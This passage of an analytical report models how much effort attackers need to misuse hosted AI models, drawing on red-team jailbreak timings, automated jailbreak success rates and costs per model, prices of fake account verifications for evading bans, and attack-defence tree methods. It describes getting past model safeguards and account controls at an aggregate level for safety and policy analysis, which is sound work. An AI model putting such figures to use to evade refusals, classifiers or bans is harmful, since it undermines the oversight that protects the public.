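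However, the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the older model with a publicly known attack, and spent most of the 10 minutes finding and applying it. For the newer model, the expert had to develop an attack that nobody had published. So the 40-fold rise shows that known methods had stopped working and that new ones took hours to develop. Later attackers may not need seven hours, because they can copy a jailbreak once it is known.

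*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also presents other comparisons by the institute, which show how uneven the safeguards are. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team.

| What differs | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Provider | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Subject of the requests, same model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
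| Access to the model | 20 minutes for open-weight | 5 hours for a well-defended hosted model |

A developer that reported only the five hours for biological misuse would mislead readers about the same model's other safeguards. Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in particular safeguards rather than to more capable models. In data from a public competition, the AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks.

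In 2026, the institute's red team needed about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology before the release, so the weakness remained after at least one earlier search. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, also says it took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, and probably refers to the same test.

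Six or seven hours is about one working day. In the invented case, an attacker as skilled as the institute's experts would need 10 + 1 = 11 days, compared with 10 for the unprotected model, if the jailbreak kept working and the attacker was never banned. A one-day delay would hardly deter someone prepared to spend weeks on a project. Safeguards like these matter only if novices take much longer than experts, or if repairs and bans force attackers to start again many times.

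### Do red-team hours set a minimum for attackers?

The AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't estimate how much longer. If a novice took 20 times as long, for example, the delay would be 140 hours, or four 35-hour weeks.

Clymer and colleagues design their red team to work faster than a novice would. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, tells them as much about the system as an attacker could learn, and gives them the same access to the internet, other AI models and jailbreaks for sale. It drops contractors who do much worse than the others. Testers can also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers in the order that suits the project.

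These precautions make the testers better than novices on average, but the risk comes from the rare novice who finds a weakness. If only one person in a thousand would find a particular weakness in a week, several thousand people looking for it will probably find it in that time, and a red team of 20 can't reproduce a search on that scale.

Automation also weakens the link between skill and time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of well-known jailbreak techniques on models from four companies. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study, used a program to assemble 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as biological or cyber misuse.

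| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | minimum only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | minimum only |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so expertise raised the success rate about 12-fold. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the rate about 26-fold. But when software with expertise already built in automates the attempts, an attacker without this expertise can make up for it with a few dozen more attempts, for $58 or $278. Timm and colleagues point out that their costs assume an attacker who has their tools, and that for anyone else the figures show only which models are harder to break.

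If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 333. The test therefore gives a minimum effort for the two models with no successes, but no maximum. It also left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, which tend to be more powerful. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

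Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve. Red-team hours measure what a particular group could do with the tools it had at the time. A developer that uses a year-old figure in the uplift model assumes that attackers haven't improved since.

### Other units of effort

Researchers have also tried to measure effort without a stopwatch. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reduces the credit for a successful attack according to the number of additional steps it took:

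score = max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, K is the number of additional steps, N is the maximum allowed, and c sets the size of the penalty. With c = 1 and N = 20, a success after 2 steps scores 0.99 and one after 10 steps scores 0.75. The average over all requests is higher for models that break easily than for models that break only after a long attack.

But an analyst can't turn the average back into effort. A score of 0.75 could mean that every attack succeeded after 10 steps, or that three-quarters succeeded immediately and the rest failed. These are very different results for an attack tree. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) proposes a measure closer to E(r): the probability of a first jailbreak when the attacker is limited to a set number of strategies and a set number of messages per strategy. Repeating the calculation for larger budgets shows how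 the chance of success grows with effort.

A message may take a second or an hour to write, so counts of steps or messages also need to be converted into time. *Risk Under Pressure* compares attacks that use equal amounts of computation, which suits automated attacks but leaves out the hours people spend designing them. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures OpenAI's total search effort. An attacker's effort depends on how much of that time passed before each discovery, and on whether the attacker had the resources to search in the same way.

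Money is easier to convert into time. Someone who earns $20 an hour could pay for the $58 search with about three hours' wages. Clymer and colleagues keep the two separate. They measure effort in time and assume that a novice has less than $30,000. This works as long as no step costs a large part of that budget. An attacker with money can also buy a jailbreak instead of spending hours finding one.

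### What does it cost to replace an account?

There is much less public data on the cost of bans. The most systematic source is an index that tracks the price of fake account verifications on more than 500 online platforms. Many platforms text new users a code to confirm that they have a working phone number, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from an analysis published in *Science*.

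| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Price of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98.60 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64.80 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.20 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.60 |

The last column applies these prices to the 20 bans in the invented case. Even in Japan, the total is less than $100, a third of one percent of a novice's $30,000. If a banned user had to replace only a phone number, the bans would add very little to the attacker's effort, and an estimate of half a day per ban would be far too high.

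A purchase doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account on average, which costs only about $1.24 at the average US price, though each failure also takes time. Prices also respond to demand. In the 30 days before national elections, they rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, so a wave of bans might make new accounts more expensive for everyone.

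We can learn little from these figures about accounts with AI developers. The University of Cambridge's announcement lists social media, dating, gaming, payment, shopping and transport services among those the index covers, but doesn't mention any AI service. The index also covers the price of passing only one kind of check. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper uses identity checks like those of login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, which a user can't pass with a phone number alone.

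The differences between countries suggest that stricter identity rules raise the price of a verification. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. A verification in Japan costs about 19 times as much as one in the United States, but the data don't show how much of the difference is due to the identification rules.

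Developers can also ask for more proof of identity where more is at stake. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. A ban sets back a user who has to regain that trust much more than one who only needs an ordinary account. The ban team therefore has to measure the effort of replacing each kind of account separately, and the developer has to use the figure for the kind the attacker needs. If an ordinary account takes an hour to replace and a trusted one takes ten working days, replacing 20 banned accounts takes less than three working days for ordinary accounts and 200 for trusted ones.

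## How do offline barriers and routes outside the service change the total?

Tests of jailbreaks and bans cover only one branch of the tree. In the invented example they account for 60 of the 260 hours, and the remaining 200 are offline work. The attacker can also get the knowledge without ever contacting the service. The total is therefore

total = W + min(h, o, n)

W is the offline work that every route requires. The hours needed to get the knowledge are h from the hosted model, o from the open-weight model and n without AI. In the example, the total is 200 + min(60, 90, 300) = 260 hours.

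The open-weight model's worse advice causes extra offline work, which counts toward o because W contains only hours that are the same on every route.

### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose the materials for the project become harder to get and W rises from 200 hours to 300. The three totals rise from 260, 290 and 500 hours to 360, 390 and 600. The hosted model remains the quickest source, still 30 hours ahead of the open-weight model. But someone who would give up after 320 hours could have finished with either model before the change, and now can't finish with any source. Adding common work deters attackers without affecting which source they prefer, because each added hour lengthens every route in the tree by an hour.

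The hosted model's barriers, by contrast, can add at most 30 hours, because the open-weight route caps the total at W + min(o, n), or 290 hours. That cap would apply even if the developer shut the service down. More offline work raises the cap, to 390 hours in this case, but the barriers can still add only 30.

If attackers differ only in their patience, the hosted model changes the outcome only for people who would give up after between 260 and 290 hours. More patient attackers can finish without it, and less patient ones can't finish even with it. The attack tree doesn't show how many people fall in that range.

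### How hard is the harm, and how much easier does the model make it?

The 260-hour total measures how hard the project is for an attacker who can choose any source. To find out how much easier the hosted model makes the project, the analyst has to remove the model from the tree and recalculate the total.

| AI models available | Quickest total (hours) | Increase when the others are removed (hours) |
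|---|---|---|
| Hosted and open-weight | 260 | – |
| Open-weight only | 290 | 30 |
| Hosted only | 260 | 0 |
| None | 500 | 240 |

The hosted model saves the attacker 30 hours compared with using the open-weight model and 240 hours compared with using no AI. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues uses the no-AI baseline, which corresponds to the 240-hour figure.

The savings from each model also can't simply be added together. Removing the hosted model alone adds 30 hours to the attacker's total and removing the open-weight model alone adds none, but removing both adds 240. This matters when a developer argues that its model makes little difference because others are available. If a second company offered an equally good hosted model behind equally strong barriers, removing either hosted model would leave the total at 260 hours. Each company could then truthfully claim that its own model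 saves attackers no time, even though the two hosted models together save 30 hours.

Two projects with the same total can also differ in how much the AI contributes. For example, a project might take 250 hours of common work, plus 10 hours to get the knowledge from the hosted model or 15 hours to get it from a library. The total using the model is again 260 hours, but the model saves only 5. A government estimating how many people could carry out either project needs the total, while a developer assessing what its own release changes needs the saving.

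### Does AI shorten the offline work?

All these figures assume that offline work takes 200 hours whether or not the attacker has a good model to consult. A model that helps people fix practical problems would make that false. Suppose the hosted model's advice cuts the offline work from 200 hours to 150, and the other sources don't. The totals become 210, 290 and 500 hours. The project is now easier, but the hosted model saves 80 hours over the next-fastest source instead of 30, so its barriers can also add as much as 80 hours to the total.

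Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models give this kind of help. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with a goal for each but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

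Very few people completed the sequence. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the group without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

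After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average.

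The 1.42 ratio compares how many people succeeded within a fixed period, so an analyst can't divide the 200 hours by it. The trial does give one point on the distribution of effort. About 6% of participants completed the core sequence within the 156 hours of sessions. For most of the others, we know only that they would have needed longer. This point is approximate because the researchers released the tasks on a schedule and didn't allow participants to study between sessions.

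The trial also covers only part of what a real project would require. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could request materials from a list, so the results don't show whether AI helps with obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. They worked on separate tasks and didn't have to combine them into one project.

### Better answers and modest results in the laboratory

Results on written tests look very different. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models and human experts how to fix common problems in experiments. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models' scores were almost 90% higher. In another AISI study, non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet. This odds ratio exaggerates the difference in success rates. If 20% of the internet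 group had succeeded (an invented figure), the AI group's success rate would be 54%, which is 2.7 times as high and still a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it.

These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial, because a novice needs more than good advice. Suppose a novice spends 30 of the 200 offline hours working out what to do and 170 practising and doing it. A model that cuts the planning time by 80% would look transformative on a written test of planning, but it would save only 24 hours, or 12% of the total.

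Models may also perform worse for novices than they do on benchmarks. Experts write the questions in many benchmarks, and they know the technical terms and which details matter. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Zhang found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them.

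AISI also reports that in its internal studies, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI doesn't publish a success rate for people without a model, so readers can't tell how much the model helped. The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because determined people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. In the one task where Hong and colleagues could check for this link, heavier users did not do better by a statistically significant margin.

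The trial surprised many forecasters. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. A researcher who helped run the trial writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the help people would get in real life. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well (40% of the AI group never uploaded an image), and other companies may later build tools that make the same model more useful.

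Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The METR post recommends running such trials about twice a year, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. The 1.42 figure therefore comes from older models, and attackers can now use better ones.

A large improvement in laboratory performance would not raise risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A smaller rise in risk makes sense if the people most likely to cause harm already have the skills, or if laboratory work is only one of several things they need.

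It is safest to calculate the tree's total with more than one value for the offline work, such as the 200 and 150 hours used above. Existing trials can't rule out either value, and the choice between them changes the saving more than most improvements in red-team measurements would.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The ceiling of 290 hours depends on how good the open-weight model is, and that changes with every release. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open-weight one and comparing their release dates.

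Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses an index that combines many benchmarks to make this comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity, as does a later result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, compares one leading Chinese open-weight model with earlier closed models, overall and in cybersecurity.

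| Source and date | Capabilities compared | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The trend is unclear. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models have been catching up. Epoch AI's broader index shows the gap growing slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The October figure for cybersecurity comes from a different test than AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

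The measured gap also depends on how the models are compared. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up when the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average gap would be six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers focus more on the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

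None of these figures measures how well an open-weight model would help with a particular project. AISI warns that its results cover only cybersecurity capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. To estimate o for a tree, testers would have to give the open-weight and hosted models the same requests and compare how useful their answers are.

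### A ceiling that falls over time

When an open-weight model catches up with a hosted one, an attacker can use it to get equally good advice without facing the hosted service's account controls and classifiers. AISI and CAISI note that people can also remove the refusals trained into the model. The price of running the model is unlikely to offset these advantages. In one of AISI's longer tests, a run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for closed models of similar ability.

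The table below continues the invented example. It assumes that the hosted model and its barriers stay the same, and that after six months an open-weight model is equally good and takes 10 hours to set up.

| Months after the start | Hosted source (hours) | Open-weight source (hours) | Quickest total (hours) | Most that stronger hosted barriers could add (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 260 | 30 |
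| 3 | 60 | 75 | 260 | 15 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 | 210 | 0 |

The total stays at 260 hours from the start to month three, while the ceiling drops from 290 hours to 275. An analyst who tracked only the total would miss that drop. By month six the attacker has switched to the open-weight model, and the hosted model's barriers no longer affect the total, however well they perform in tests.

By then, the developer will probably have released a better model. Suppose the new model has the same 60 hours of barriers and its advice shortens the offline work from 200 hours to 120. The route through it takes 60 + 120 = 180 hours, compared with 210 for the open-weight model, so stronger barriers could again add at most 30 hours, but the whole project now takes 80 fewer hours than it did at the start. Safeguards on a hosted model delay the spread of its newest capabilities for roughly as long as open-weight models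 take to catch up, but they can't keep the total from falling.

This delay can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. In the tree, their work would add hours to steps every route includes. How much they can do in four or seven months depends on the field, since updating software is usually quicker than changing how an industry controls its materials.

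Developers can't raise the ceiling again by withdrawing an open-weight model, because people still have copies. They may be able to keep it from falling as far in particular fields. The AI Security Institute cites early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of a model's training data can keep it from learning dangerous skills without removing harmless ones, though it is unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice. If it worked, the open-weight route could still take 90 hours for one kind of project even as the models improved at everything else.

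The tree also treats the sources of knowledge as alternatives, but an attacker can combine help from several requests or models that each look harmless.

### Routes missing from the tree

If u is the effort of the quickest route that the tree's authors missed, the true minimum is

true minimum = min(listed minimum, u)

The least effort an attacker needs can't be higher than the listed minimum of 260 hours. If the easiest unlisted route takes u = 400 hours, the least effort stays at 260, and if u is 150, it drops to 150. So even if the analyst knows exactly how long every listed step takes, 260 hours is an upper bound on the least effort, not a guaranteed minimum.

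The same doubt applies to the 200 offline hours common to every route in the tree. They look unavoidable, but the tree may be missing a route that avoids most of them. For example, an attacker might be able to pay an unsuspecting supplier to do part of the work.

A missing step has the opposite effect. If the tree leaves out a 50-hour task that every listed route requires, the shortest route takes 310 hours, not the calculated 260. The upper bound therefore holds only if each listed route would work as drawn. Reviewers need to ask both whether there is another way to reach the goal and whether completing every step on a listed route would achieve it.

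An incomplete attack tree can overstate or understate the time the hosted model saves. Suppose the tree omits an outside source that takes 75 hours. The total is still 260 hours, but without the hosted model it would be 275, so the model saves 15 hours instead of 30. If the tree instead omits a way to get the same knowledge from the hosted model in 35 hours, the total falls to 235 hours and the saving rises to 55.

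Schneier recommends reviewing an attack tree repeatedly, but accepts that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack". He adds that analysts can reuse a finished tree as part of a larger one, so each round of review benefits later projects. This approach is convincing for a safe, where the ways in change slowly and many people have studied them. But with AI models, a tree that was complete in January may lack an important route by June because somebody has released a new model.

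Review also doesn't show how many routes are still missing. Two teams working separately can estimate this roughly with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose each team lists 10 routes and 5 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's routes, so if it finds all routes equally easily, its 10 are about half of the total. That suggests about 20 routes, of which the teams have found 15. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to think of the same obvious routes and overlook the same obscure ones. The estimate also doesn't measure the cost of the missing routes, and one of them matters more than the other four if it is the cheapest.

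## Which barrier is worth strengthening, and against which attackers?

An attack tree gives the total effort for one fixed set of barriers. To decide which barrier to improve, an analyst recalculates that total for each affordable combination of improvements and compares the results. The answer also depends on the attacker, because an improvement that stops one person may make no difference to another.

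### Adding defences to the tree

*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) describes an attack-defence tree as a game between an attacker and a defender. An attack node can have a defence node attached to it, representing a measure that blocks the attack. The analyst can split a defence into parts with ANDs and ORs, just like an attack, and attach a counter-attack to it. In one example, someone can attack a server as an insider, as an outsider or by stealing the machine. A firewall blocks the outsider but leaves the other two routes open.

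In the bank tree from Wideł's thesis, a thief uses a fake website to collect a customer's login details. The bank can defend against this by requiring a code sent by text message for every transfer, but the thief can then steal the customer's phone.

Once the analyst has decided which measures are in place, the tree reduces to an ordinary attack tree. If the attacker cannot counter a measure, the analyst removes the attack it blocks. If the attacker can, the attack becomes an AND of its original steps and the counter-attack. The analyst can then calculate the minimum as before.

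Wideł assigns 100 units of time to getting the login details, 5 to the transfer and 20 to stealing the phone. The quickest theft therefore takes 105 units without any measures and 125 with text-message codes. If the customer also chooses a strong password and covers the keypad at cash machines, the quickest theft still takes 125 units, because those two measures block only slower attacks.

The codes seem to add more protection than Wideł suggests, because they lower the thief's best available chance of success from 57% to 11%. He suggests that they don't add much because, when he compares attacks by time, skill and chance of success together, two of the three best attacks are the same with and without the codes.

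### Choosing measures within a budget

Aslanyan and Nielson (2015), in *Pareto Efficient Solutions of Attack-Defence Trees*, rate an attack by the chance of success the attacker can guarantee however the defender responds. If cost matters too, there may be no single best attack, so they calculate a Pareto front.

In an invented example, one attack takes 20 hours and succeeds 50% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the defender watches for it. Another takes 60 hours and succeeds 40% of the time whether or not the defender watches for it. An analyst who ignored the defender's response would drop the second attack, since the first is both faster and more likely to work. If the defender does respond, the first attack is still faster but the second is more likely to work, so both belong on the Pareto front.

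The time needed to check every combination of the two players' actions grows exponentially with the number of actions. Aslanyan and Nielson also give a method that works through the tree once, and it returns the same result as the full check if no action appears more than once in the tree.

A developer with a limited budget faces the choice in a different order. It has to pick its measures first, and attackers then look for the best route past them. Wideł handles this by listing the attacks together with the smallest sets of measures that would block each one. A computer then treats every measure as a yes-or-no decision and solves the following problem, where B is the budget:

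maximise M, subject to:

- total price of the chosen measures ≤ B
- M ≤ cost of each attack that the chosen measures don't block

M ends up equal to the cost of the cheapest remaining attack. The same method can instead maximise the number of blocked attacks, but that may lead to a worse choice. The bank tree contains seven attacks. Suppose the three measures have the same price and the budget covers only one.

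| Measure | Attacks blocked | Time for the quickest remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 105 |
| Covering the keypad | 1 | 105 |
| Strong password | 2 | 105 |
| Text-message codes | 2 | 125 |

The password and the codes block two attacks each, but only the codes slow down a thief who picks the quickest one.

Wideł's list leaves out attacks that no measure can block, so M can be too high. With only the codes in place, the quickest attack left on the list takes 345 units, but a thief who also steals the phone needs only 125. The program still picks the best measures, because the missing attacks take just as long whatever the defender chooses. But the analyst has to compare M with the quickest missing attack before reporting a total.

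Wideł's software solved each problem within a second for a 68-node tree about tampering with electricity meters. In the worst case, the time to build the list grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

A defender may also want to know the cheapest way to block every attack. If all attacks can be blocked, Wideł finds it by swapping the players, so that the defender looks for the cheapest route. As in Mauw and Oostdijk's example, costs add up at an OR, and only the lowest counts at an AND.

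This simple bottom-up rule fails when one measure blocks attacks in several branches, for the same reason it fails when attackers can reuse a step. Suppose an identity check costs 6 and blocks two routes, while separate measures would block each route for 4. The rule picks the separate measures, for a total of 8, but the defender needs to spend only 6. Wideł's methods for repeated steps avoid this mistake.

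Developers usually can't block every route to AI misuse, whatever their budget, because some routes lie outside their service. They can only try to raise the total effort an attacker needs.

### Which improvement helps in the running example?

In the running example, the attacker needs 260 hours with the hosted model, 290 with the open-weight model and 500 without AI. The table shows the effect of several improvements, assuming that adding hours to one barrier doesn't change the others.

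| Hours added | Hosted model | Open-weight model | No AI | Quickest total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 290 | 500 | 260 | – |
| 80 to model safeguards | 340 | 290 | 500 | 290 | 30 |
| 30 to account controls | 290 | 290 | 500 | 290 | 30 |
| Both of the above | 370 | 290 | 500 | 290 | 30 |
| 25 to offline work | 285 | 315 | 525 | 285 | 25 |
| 30 to account controls and 25 to offline work | 315 | 315 | 525 | 315 | 55 |
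| 100 to the open-weight route | 260 | 390 | 500 | 260 | 0 |
| 80 to model safeguards and 100 to the open-weight route | 340 | 390 | 500 | 340 | 80 |

Outside sources cap the total, so once either of the first two improvements is in place, the other adds nothing. The 25 hours of offline work still count in full.

An improvement that gains nothing by itself can be valuable in combination with another. Making the open-weight route 100 hours longer has no effect while the hosted model is quicker. But stronger model safeguards gain 30 hours alone and 80 hours when combined with the longer open-weight route. An analyst who assessed each improvement separately would rank the longer route last and miss the best pair in the table.

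The price of an added hour can be misleading too. Suppose the 80 hours of model safeguards cost $400,000, the 30 hours of account controls $150,000 and the 25 hours of offline work $200,000. The first two cost $5,000 for each hour added. But the safeguards' 80 added hours yield a gain of only 30, so each hour gained costs about $13,300, compared with $5,000 for the account controls and $8,000 for the offline work. With $400,000 to spend, someone could buy the safeguards and gain 30 hours, or buy the other two for $350,000 and gain 55. An AI developer may not be able to buy the offline work, because governments and suppliers control many of the offline barriers.

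The 50 hours of safeguards above the cap still offer some protection if the estimates are wrong. If the open-weight route actually takes 320 hours, the stronger safeguards gain 60 hours and the account controls still gain 30. If the existing safeguards take only 15 hours to beat instead of 40, the total is still 290 hours with the stronger safeguards but 265 with the better account controls.

### A framework for systems built on language models

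*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, published in March 2026, applies attack-defence trees to a hypothetical healthcare assistant. The attackers may want to interfere with medical procedures, obtain patient records or make the records unavailable. The paper measures the difficulty of each step with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating software weaknesses:

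score = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × interaction

The four factors reflect whether the attacker can work over a network, how complicated the attack is, what access it requires and whether another person has to act. A higher score means an easier step, up to a maximum of 3.89. To score a step, the analyst finds a similar weakness in a public database and uses its rating.

At an OR node, the framework takes the highest score, since the attacker chooses the easiest option. At an AND node, it takes the lowest, so an attack is as difficult as its hardest step. Most attacks in the paper have two stages, gaining a foothold in the system and then exploiting it. A control changes one or more of the four factors, and the analyst rates the control's cost from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

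The framework compares four typical plans with the original system but doesn't search for the best combination of controls. The table shows the results for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model malicious instructions.

| What the defender strengthens | First-stage score | Second-stage score | Score for the whole attack | Cost levels of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
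| One way of gaining a foothold | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| All ways of gaining a foothold | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Second stage only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Both stages | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Strengthening a single way of gaining a foothold helps little, because the attacker can use another. Strengthening all of them lowers the score to 1.62, and adding controls on the second stage doesn't lower it further. The paper presents this as a way to avoid redundant controls, but still describes human approval of high-impact actions as a useful extra safeguard.

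But the lack of a further reduction follows from the rule for ANDs, so it is weak evidence about the healthcare assistant. The rule suits skill levels but not hours of work, which add up. If each of two stages took 50 hours and the defender added 20 to each, the total would rise from 100 to 140 hours.

The framework also leaves out much of what account controls do. Alerts, logs and audits don't affect its scores because they don make a single successful attack harder. That may be reasonable for an attack that needs to work only once. But if an attacker needs answers from a model over several weeks, monitoring can get their accounts banned many times.

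Another rule can make a system look safer than it is. The framework treats the second stage as complicated if at least half of the ways of gaining a foothold are complicated. If there are two ways, making one complicated is therefore enough to make the whole stage count as complicated, even though an attacker can still use the other. The paper calls its treatment of ties conservative, but it assumes the harder case, which favours the defender.

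Nobody attacked a real system to check the scores. Most of the attacks start with the same overall rating, 7.5 out of 10, so the paper recommends using the scores mainly to compare controls. An analyst can't convert the scores into hours of work.

### When does an attack pay?

Up to this point, the attacker has wanted to reach the goal with as little effort as possible. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, model an attacker who wants to make a profit and may decide not to attack at all. The expected profit from a set of steps is

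profit = P × G − sum of (cost + expected penalty) over all steps in the set

P is the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and G is the gain if it does. Each step has a cost, a chance of success, and two penalties, one that applies if the step succeeds and another if it fails. The attacker chooses the most profitable set of steps, or does nothing if every set would lose money.

In their example, an attacker needs step C and either A or B. Each step costs 100, succeeds 80% of the time and brings a penalty of 1,000 whether it succeeds or not. The gain is 10,000.

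- A and C together succeed 64% of the time, so the expected profit is 6,400 − 2,200 = 4,200.
- A, B and C together succeed 76.8% of the time, so the expected profit is 7,680 − 3,300 = 4,380.

The attacker does best by attempting all three steps, although A and C would be enough if both worked. A search for the cheapest route would never include this set, because it contains a step the attacker may not need.

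The cheapest route can also lose money while a more expensive one makes a profit. Suppose success is worth $10,000 to an attacker and failure carries a $2,000 penalty.

| | Cheaper route | More expensive route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 60% |
| Expected gain | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected penalty | $1,800 | $800 |
| Expected profit | −$1,800 | $2,200 |

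If the penalty for failure rises to $8,000, the attacker loses an average of $200 on the more expensive route, and neither route is profitable. The defender has stopped this attacker without making any step harder. An analyst who counted only hours would conclude that a higher risk of prosecution achieved nothing.

An attacker's profit is harder to calculate than cost, because the best choice at an OR node can depend on the rest of the attack. Suppose a successful attack pays $10,000, and one option costs $1,000 more than another but raises the chance of completing that part of the attack by 20 percentage points. If the rest of the attack is certain to succeed, the more expensive option adds $2,000 to the expected gain and is worth buying. If the rest succeeds only 40% of the time, that option adds $800 and isn't worth buying. Strengthening one barrier can therefore change how attackers approach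 another.

Jürgenson and Willemson's method may therefore have to check a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of steps. They tested it on random trees with up to 27 steps, because larger trees took too long.

The model fits fraud better than attempts to cause mass harm. Someone who wants revenge may value success enormously or not care about punishment, and an analyst would have to invent a dollar figure for either. Penalties also deter only people who expect to be caught. The hours that an attacker seeking revenge is willing to spend may be easier to estimate than their profit.

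### Attackers with different limits

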